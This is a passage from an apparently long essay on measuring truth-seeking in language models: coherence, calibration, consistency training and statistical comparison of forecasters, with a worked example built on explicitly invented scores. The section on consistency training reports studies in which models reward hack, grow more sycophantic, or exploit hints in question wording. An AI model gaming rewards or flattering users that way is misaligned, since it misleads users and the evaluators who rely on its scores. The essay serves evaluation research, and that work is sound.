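The usual reply is to validate the measure where labels exist and apply it where they don't. He and colleagues found that entrenchment, which the Martingale Score measures, predicts lower accuracy in forecasting, and they propose the score as a proxy for reasoning quality where the truth is unavailable or still unfolding. This assumes that the link holds for new subjects and models, and that it still holds after developers train models to improve the score. The link is unclear even for paper review. *Defining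 AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that it holds there, but He and colleagues suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

Part of the case for coherence does not depend on showing that it correlates with accuracy. If a model's probabilities violate the laws of probability, some of them must be less accurate than they could be. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) similarly uses incoherence to bound calibration error. In a simple case, a model gives 60% to each of 100 claims and 60% to each of their negations. Exactly half of these 200 statements are true whatever the facts are, so the model's calibration error is ten percentage points.

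A model can be coherent and wrong, so an evaluator needs evidence that coherent models tend to be accurate before treating coherence as a good sign.

### General capability as a common cause

Larger and better-trained models do better on almost every test. They could be both more coherent and more accurate even if coherence told an evaluator nothing beyond how capable a model is. The **partial correlation** addresses this by removing the part of each quantity that a third one predicts. If *r* is the correlation between coherence and accuracy, and *g* and *h* are their correlations with capability, it equals

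(*r* − *gh*) / √((1 − *g*²)(1 − *h*²)).

Suppose coherence and accuracy correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with capability at 0.85. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between coherence and accuracy is (0.80 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225), or 0.28. It would be 0.73 if the correlations with capability were 0.50, and 0.04 if they were 0.89. A published correlation of 0.80 is therefore compatible with a strong remaining link or almost none. Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.3 to 0.7.

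Few published results deal with this problem. Andrews and Sarkar report a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models, without adjusting for capability. Paleka and colleagues concede that part of the correlation they found between consistency and forecasting performance arises because more capable models do better on both. For comparison, they calculated how well errors on MMLU exam questions predict the Brier score.

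| Correlation with the Brier score | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Consistency violations, as a bettor's profit | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Consistency violations, by the sampling measure | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Paleka and colleagues do not give partial correlations, but the table sets a lower limit on them if all the figures cover the same forecasters. If consistency has a correlation of *a* with the Brier score, and MMLU has a smaller correlation of *b*, the partial correlation is at least √((*a*² − *b*²)/(1 − *b*²)), whatever the correlation between consistency and MMLU. When consistency is measured by the bettor's profit, this limit is 0.34 on the platform questions and 0.33 on the news questions. Consistency therefore carried some information in this sample that MMLU scores did not. But MMLU is a crude measure of capability, so adjusting for it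 removes only part of capability's effect.

He and colleagues come closest to a proper control. They adjusted for which model produced each answer, which removes the effect of stable differences in ability between models, and their forecasting result held.

Adjusting for capability can also discard some of what the evaluator wants to measure, if coherence is part of what makes a model capable. Comparing answers within one model, as the stronger validation of mutual predictability does, avoids both problems if the questions are similarly difficult.

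### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have long debated a similar question about human judgement. Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence, whether a person's judgements obey logic and probability, from correspondence, whether they match the world. A weather forecaster with a good record but a poor grasp of probability does well by correspondence and badly by coherence.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that coherence is not a universal standard of rationality. They found little evidence that people who violate coherence norms suffer for it. Their argument covers choices as well as probabilities. Incoherent probabilities must reduce accuracy somewhat under the Brier score, but the reduction from a small violation is tiny, so this result is compatible with their argument.

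Later work on forecasters was more favourable to coherence. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of coherence and consistency. This comparison has the same weakness as those of language models, because superforecasters also tend to score well on intelligence tests, which may explain their coherence.

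### Seven ways of failing to seek truth

If truth-seeking were a single trait, separate measures of it should agree with one another and with accuracy. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, from an Anthropic fellowship project, tests this. It divides failures of truth-seeking into seven kinds and looks for a measure of each.

| Failure | What it looks like | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | A reply gives many technical details and passes over gaps in the basic ideas | Judge's rating |
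| Over-optimising for acceptability | A chatbot is asked to design a sport in which men and women perform equally well, and will not name the relevant differences between them | Judge's rating |
| Parroting common wisdom | A reply applies familiar ideas that have little to do with the problem | Judge's rating |
| Confirmation bias | Reasoning strengthens the belief the model started with | Martingale Score |
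| Latent sycophancy | A user's opinion keeps opposing points out of the reasoning | Change in the reasoning when the user states a view |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Answers to different questions do not fit together | Mutual predictability |
| Lack of predictive power | A reply is too vague to be wrong | Uplift, which failed |

For the three failures in the table that need a judge's rating, the researchers tried about a dozen designs built on language models. The best one used debate, and after calibration on three human-labelled examples, its ratings correlated at 0.595 with human ratings on a set of difficult conceptual questions. The essay compares this with the agreement between two panels of reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, which it prints as 5.8, presumably a slip for 0.58. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as expert panels agree with each other, though on a different task.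 Picking the best of a dozen designs tends to overstate its performance, so the correlation might be lower on new questions. The essay leaves open whether the ratings would stay meaningful if developers trained models to score well on them.

The researchers then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. When the test differed from the training, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. It transferred well in only two cases, each with the same subject in training and testing. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasting questions improved consistency. None of the training in this comparison made forecasts more accurate. Across system prompts, forecasting accuracy did not correlate with accuracy in paper review.

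The essay concludes that truth-seeking is probably a cluster of separate abilities, so evaluators need several measures. Poor transfer is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because a model can learn a shortcut specific to one test, and then its training may not transfer even to a closely related skill. The essay calls the study preliminary and warns against treating it as conclusive. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a measure validated in one subject will work in another.

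### Forcing forecasts to be consistent

A measure can track accuracy among existing models but stop doing so once people optimise models for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Paleka and colleagues tested for this problem with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that makes a model's forecasts more consistent without retraining it.

1. The program writes questions linked to the original one, such as its negation.
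2. It asks the model, in this case GPT-4o mini, for a probability for each.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities that a bettor would trade towards for the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the one for the original question.

One pass of the program does not always make the model's probabilities consistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a claim, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program would return about 55% for the claim and 65% for the first paraphrase, which still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore ran the program on its own output, up to four times. With negation, each extra pass doubles the number of questions, so four passes take 16 questions.

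The forecasts became more consistent with the rules the program enforced, especially negation. They did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

This is consistent with the proof that repairing incoherence reduces total squared error, because the proof covers the total over all the linked questions, while a forecasting test scores only the original one. Suppose a model gives 50% to a claim and 70% to its negation, and the repair changes these to 40% and 60%. If the claim is true, the squared error on the claim rises from 0.25 to 0.36, while the error on the negation falls from 0.49 to 0.36. The total falls by 0.02, but the test score gets worse because it counts only the claim.

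Dragonevskiy got similarly mixed results when he moved a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of equivalent questions in different formats.

### Training a model against a bettor

Training could in principle do better, because it can change how a model reaches its probabilities as well as the numbers it reports. Andrews (2026) suggests using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a penalty during training, alongside other training signals. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that developers should train models on the relations between their answers as well as on individual answers. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy such an objective with cautious, unhelpful replies that avoid contradiction, so they propose combining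 this objective with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show how this can go wrong. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to answer factual questions correctly. In some runs he added a penalty equal to the most a bettor could profit on two kinds of pair: a claim and its negation, and the same claim in two question formats. In a second experiment he also trained the model with the Brier score on the paired claims whose truth was known.

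| | Facts only, first experiment | Facts and penalty | Facts only, second experiment | Facts, penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical negation violation | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit across formats | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

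With the penalty alone, the four runs differed in ways the averages don't show. One run became coherent and stayed about as accurate as the models trained only on facts. Two others fell to chance on chains of comparisons. When a run failed, the model either gave every claim a probability of about 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the truth.

The failed runs had also trained on labelled facts, so labels on other facts did not protect the claims the penalty acted on. Adding the Brier score to those claims mostly solved the problem, and eight of ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The second experiment also kept the best version of each model by a score that included accuracy on separate facts, which may explain part of the recovery.

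The penalty still had an effect beyond that of Brier training, which alone lowered the typical negation violation only to 0.118 and did not reduce the profit across formats. With the penalty, coherence also improved in all ten runs on transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, A is higher than C), a pattern not used in training. But accuracy improved little or not at all, and the method was less stable in a 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four fell to about 51% accuracy on facts.

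Paleka and colleagues also suggest defending against Goodhart's law by having an adversary look for checks that the model will fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version in which a small network chose among four real bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its budget on the real bets. Training against it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model about as coherent as training against the exact best bettor did, but average accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 73.5%. A better adversary can find more inconsistencies, but it can't identify which consistent answers are true.

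### When the consistent behaviour is a bad one

Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. Africa and Mani tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training suppressed some brittle faults, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it amplified more coherent faults, especially sycophancy.

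A likely reason is that such training favours behaviour that stays the same when a prompt is reworded. A model that cheats only under certain phrasings will stop cheating, while one that always agrees with the user is already consistent. The training could remove the one independent belief of the 1543 chatbot, which followed the Church on everything except heliocentrism.

Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and searching for faults again afterwards. Their models had artificial faults, and language models did some of the grading, so the effect may differ in models that people use.

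The results of consistency training also depend on which answers are required to agree. Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when only the user's stated preference changes. Training a model to keep its answer the same in such cases would reduce sycophancy where the preference is irrelevant. But a user's opinion is sometimes evidence, as when a driver suspects her car's battery is faulty, and a model trained to ignore all such opinions would update too little.

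### Training on outcomes

Training on outcomes has a better record so far. The fellowship project used the Brier score as the reward for reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, which improved both calibration and resolution. Supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, improved resolution less and made calibration worse. The reinforcement learning also made models less likely to sacrifice substance for acceptability, although it did not directly target that failure.

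Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did this on a larger scale. They had language models write about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. It earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

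*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²,

which is highest when *q* equals *p*, and then equals *p*².

This reward encourages honest probabilities but gives the model little reason to search for answers to hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 2% to 5% increases *p*² by only about 0.002. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a reward for correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point, the same improvement adds about 0.03 more to the expected reward. Because this extra reward doesn't depend on *q*, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest probability. In their tests, rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, and rewarding only the Brier score discouraged exploration on hard questions.

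The combined reward improved accuracy and calibration on questions from May to August 2025, and the better calibration carried over to other benchmarks. The model also became more consistent overall on the checks by Paleka and colleagues, although Chandak and colleagues had not trained it for consistency. The fellowship project also found that, in forecasting, training for accuracy improved consistency, but training for consistency did not improve accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a model's answers become more consistent as its picture of the world improves, but there are many ways to make them consistent without improving that picture.

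Not every improvement in calibration has this effect. Matta and colleagues found that common methods of reducing calibration error left violations of coherence unchanged. A method that only rescales a model's confidence doesn't change what the model has learned about the world.

Outcome rewards are also imperfect, because a single outcome is a noisy signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a coin toss. A forecast of 50% always has a squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 90% has an error of 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half. The unjustified 90% forecast does worse on average, at 0.41, but training rewards it whenever the coin happens to land on the predicted side. Chandak and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions partly for this reason, since a model can get half of them right with bad reasoning.

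A model can also exploit flaws in the questions. When Chandak and colleagues left in questions whose wording gave away the answer, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

### Training for wider reasoning

Outcome training requires known outcomes, so the fellowship project developed **reasoning coverage** for questions without them, such as those in philosophy. The researchers list the considerations in a piece of human writing and reward the model for the share it mentions. The model isn't penalised for adding considerations the writer missed or for reaching a different conclusion, so the human examples need not be especially good. The training questions came from r/ChangeMyView, digitised books and highly cited papers published after the model's training data ended.

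The trained model improved greatly on other subjects and other measures, mainly because it could use much longer reasoning. It also began to write its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, though nobody had rewarded it for this. But the researchers thought it had become better at raising considerations, and not obviously better at judging them. The reward may encourage this because it doesn't penalize irrelevant points.

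Brier training should in theory supply the missing judgement. But when the researchers trained a model for coverage and then on the Brier score, the result was poor, which surprised them. They recommend choosing one method based on the intended use. They report only that order of training, so training for both at once might still work.

System prompts were the only intervention that worked robustly across the different failures. In forecasting, the gap between the best and worst prompts was about 30% as large as the gap between models that differed roughly a hundredfold in size. Prompts are also easy to change, so a developer could tune one to a published test.

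The project's software, described in *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, lets developers train models on the same signals that evaluators use to score them. Evaluators should therefore find out which measures a developer trained on or tuned prompts for, and rely more on the other measures, using new questions for each.

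## Reaching a verdict on a model: a worked example

This example shows how an evaluator can combine these tests to judge three hypothetical models. Model A gives the most correct answers about settled facts, but its probabilities conflict with one another, and as it reasons it grows more confident in whatever answer it started with. Model B gives fewer correct answers, but its probabilities are well calibrated and it revises them in response to evidence. Model C's probabilities are almost perfectly coherent, but it never revises them.

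### Starting from the claim

"Which model seeks truth?" is too vague a question to test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators start from the claim they want to make about a system, then ask what evidence would support it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to the same approach for policymakers, gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving them doesn't show that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that also takes common sense, adaptability and other abilities that the problems don't test.

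This table matches three claims that a buyer might care about to the tests that bear on them most.

| Claim | Tests | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable for looking up facts | Correct, wrong and declined answers to new labelled questions, in original and reworded form | Many wrong answers, or a large fall in accuracy after rewording |
| A sound forecaster | Brier score on events after the model's release, split into calibration and resolution | No improvement on the base rate, or on any market price the model saw |
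| Fit to help with open research questions | Coherence, entrenchment, size of updates, sycophancy, and outcome tests in the nearest field that has answers | A clear failure on any of these |

Coherence matters much less for the first claim than for the third. Someone who wants the date of a treaty loses little if the model would give inconsistent probabilities about it.

### The scores

All the figures in this table are invented. The factual test has 1,000 questions. The forecasting test has 900, and 30% of the events happened, so a model that gave every event a 30% probability would get a Brier score of 0.210.

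| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: correct | 78% | 66% | 71% |
| Facts: wrong | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Facts: declined | 2% | 29% | 5% |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.180 | 0.208 |
| Calibration error | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Resolution | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Negation violation | 0.130 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Noise floor | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| Martingale Score | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Average change of belief while reasoning | 9 points | 8 points | 0 points |
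| Size of updates, as a share of what the evidence warrants | 45% | 85% | 0% |
| Sycophancy: extra shift when the opinion is the user's (log odds) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

### Whether the forecasting gap is real

B's Brier score is 0.010 better than A's, which could be luck. To find out, the evaluator subtracts one model's squared error from the other's on each question. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of their average over *n* questions is 0.15/√*n*, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. A gap of 0.01 therefore clears zero if

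*n* > (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 864.

With 900 questions, the interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0198, so B's lead only just counts as statistically significant.

An evaluator who is still planning the test should aim for more than 864 questions. If the true gap is 0.01, the observed gap will fall below 0.01 about half the time, so 864 questions give only an even chance of detecting it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula that replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection.

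| True gap in Brier score | Questions for a 50% chance of detection | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 220 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 860 | 1,770 |
| 0.005 | 3,460 | 7,060 |

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a similar figure for forecasts scored against a market price. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes four times as many.

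Published comparisons fit this arithmetic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Claude models without search on up to about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's, which exceeded the margin of error, while a gap of 0.004 between two versions of Claude Sonnet did not. Scores varied more by subject than by version. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, so evaluators should not compare Brier scores from different mixes of questions.

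The calculation assumes that both models answered the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, and subtracting one model's error from the other's on each question removes this shared difficulty. If A's and B's squared errors each have a standard deviation of 0.20 and correlate at 0.72, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. An evaluator who treated the two averages as coming from separate sets of questions would need about 3,070 questions instead of 860. *AIA Forecaster* warns that gaps like this are hard to detect with separate intervals for each model.

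It also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 900 questions came in 300 groups of three, such as three questions about one election, and the difference between the two models' scores were the same for every question in a group, the test would give only as much information as 300 independent questions. The margin would grow from 0.010 to 0.017, and B's lead would no longer be significant. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

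Even if B's lead is real, it comes entirely from calibration. A has slightly better resolution. If an evaluator used past results to correct both models' probabilities, and the corrections worked perfectly on new questions, A would score 0.172 and B 0.176. The test would need about 5,400 questions for the interval around a gap that small to exclude zero. B is the better forecaster as it stands, but a user who can correct A's overconfidence has little reason to prefer B. C is only 0.002 better than the base rate, so the test gives no good evidence that C can forecast at all.

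### How noise changes the coherence scores

A's negation violation is 2.6 times B's. Part of each violation is only the variation between identical requests, which the noise floor estimates. Subtracting the floor from the violation would remove too much. If the noise and the lasting inconsistency are independent and roughly normal, with averages of zero, their squares add up. The lasting part is then

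- √(0.130² − 0.050²) = 0.120 for A,
- √(0.050² − 0.040²) = 0.030 for B, and
- √(0.010² − 0.006²) = 0.008 for C.

A's lasting inconsistency is therefore four times B's. The evaluator can check this by averaging four answers to each question, which halves the noise. B's violation should then fall to about 0.036 and A's only to 0.123. When Li, He and Li averaged two sets of answers from the commercial model Jev, its violation fell only from 0.064 to 0.063, so very little of it was noise.

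These formulas are rough for models that state only a few round numbers. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) estimated noise by rerunning 200 prompts on each model with a new random seed. When models stated their beliefs directly, about half of the repeated answers were identical, which a normal distribution would not produce.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation into fixed errors that repetition will not average out.

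### Accurate but incoherent

Model A might have high accuracy but low coherence because it memorised many statements without connecting them. It might also be sensitive to wording or bad at expressing confidence as a number.

The last explanation is the easiest to test. A's scores for coherence, entrenchment and updating all depend on stated probabilities, so difficulty stating them could distort all three. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks with a similar format sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. The evaluator should repeat part of the test using sample shares instead of stated probabilities. If A's answers are still incoherent, difficulty stating probabilities is not the whole explanation.

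The evaluator can reword the factual questions to separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a model that memorised a published question will do better on the original than on a paraphrase, while a model with the underlying skill will do equally well on both. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by an average of 7 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models also often fail the original question and get a paraphrase right. The evaluator should therefore count both the answers that become wrong after rewording and those that become right.

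Suppose A gets 90 questions right only in the original wording and 30 right only in the new one. Sensitivity to wording alone should produce roughly equal numbers, so the difference of 60 suggests that A memorised some questions. The new versions might just be harder, but that is unlikely if B does equally well on both.

A's accuracy falls from 78% to 72% on the reworded questions, which is still the highest. On the original questions, B is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.8 of the credit for a correct one. If A's share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 26% on the reworded questions and B's results stay the same, that threshold falls to about 0.3.

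A's incoherence may even be useful to people who rely on A for facts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models and found that persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and a sign of error on them. If the same is true of A, users could check the answers on which its probabilities conflict.

### Coherent but uninformative

C may be coherent only because it gives about 30% to nearly every event and 70% to its negation. Conditional questions would reveal this, as they do for a forecaster who always says 50%. If C passes them, its beliefs probably fit together but are wrong or out of date, and the evaluator should look for what its errors have in common.

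C also has the best possible scores for entrenchment and sycophancy, but only because its beliefs never change. Keeping a belief is sometimes right, so the evaluator has to compare C's changes of belief with what the evidence warrants. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a test that could distinguish justified stability from a failure to update, in which a model sees a record of coin tosses and then 8, 16 or 32 new ones. Suppose a model's estimated probability of heads is 60%, and 8 of the next 32 tosses are heads. The overall share of heads drops to 33% (14 of 42) if the estimate came from 6 heads in 10 tosses, but only to 59% if it came from 600 heads in 1,000. C's beliefs did not change at all even when strong evidence warranted it, so C is stubborn rather than well informed.

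### Why not average the scores

Suppose the evaluator rescales each measure so that the best of the three models gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The stubborn model, C, then has the highest average across factual accuracy, Brier score, negation violation, Martingale Score and sycophancy, with 0.68 compared to 0.64 for B and 0.33 for A. Adding the size of updates as a sixth measure puts B first with 0.70, ahead of C with 0.57 and A with 0.36.

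Real rankings can be just as fragile. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of 4,576 models based on six benchmarks. Removing one largely redundant benchmark moved the leader to fourth place, and the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. The overall leader ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

Different weights would not solve the problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, under any weighted average, a system can score higher overall than another even though it is worse on the quality that matters most. For example, with six equal weights, a system that scores 1 on five measures and 0 on responding to evidence averages 0.83, which is higher than the average of a system that scores 0.80 on everything.

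There is still a good case for a single number. A buyer has to choose one model, and a long table lets each vendor advertise the row on which its model does best. An evaluator who commits to a formula in advance cannot favour a model by deciding afterwards which rows to emphasise. For a narrow claim, a single number can also account for the harm errors do, as when a factual score deducts more points for more harmful errors.

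*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions under which several measures can support one ranking. One condition is that the models can be arranged along a single line so that each measure's scores fall away on either side of one peak. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures it examined, 1,426 met this condition across all 57 MMLU subjects.

The three invented models don't meet this condition. From best to worst, they rank A, C, B on factual accuracy; B, A, C on forecasting; and C, B, A on coherence. A beats C on two of the three measures, C beats B on two, and B beats A on two, so a majority vote among the measures gives a cycle instead of a ranking.

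A better procedure is to set minimum standards for each claim and use a single score only to rank the models that meet them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows this use of composite scores. On these results, A is the best choice for looking up facts if errors do little harm or users check the answers, and B is the best if errors do serious harm. B is also the best forecaster without correction. For open research questions, A fails on coherence, entrenchment and sycophancy, and C fails on response to evidence, which leaves only B. B's results make it a reasonable assistant to try on such questions, but they don't show that its conclusions will be true.

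### What to report

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, found agreement that reporting is weak. A report on whether a model seeks truth should include at least the following.

- The claim under test, and the minimum scores that the evaluator set before seeing any results.
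- The readout, and the results of a second readout on part of the test.
- The full prompts, including any system prompt, with the sampling settings and whether related questions shared a session.
- The number of repeats and the noise floor for each process measure.
- The dates on which people wrote the questions and learned the answers, next to the model's release date and stated training cutoff.
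- The judge model, its version and instructions, and how well it agrees with people about changes of belief as well as levels.
- The number of questions, how many independent groups they form, and an interval for each difference between models.
- Held-out checks, meaning new questions and at least one measure that the developer did not train on or tune prompts for.
- A comparison of the model with itself. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a test on two samples from the same model, which should find no difference.
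- The opposite check, on a model with a known fault. An entrenchment test should give a higher score when the prompt tells the model to argue only for its first view, as He and colleagues found in forecasting.
- The score on every question, so that others can recompute the results with different weights or groups. If the questions have to stay private, the evaluator can publish the scores without the text.
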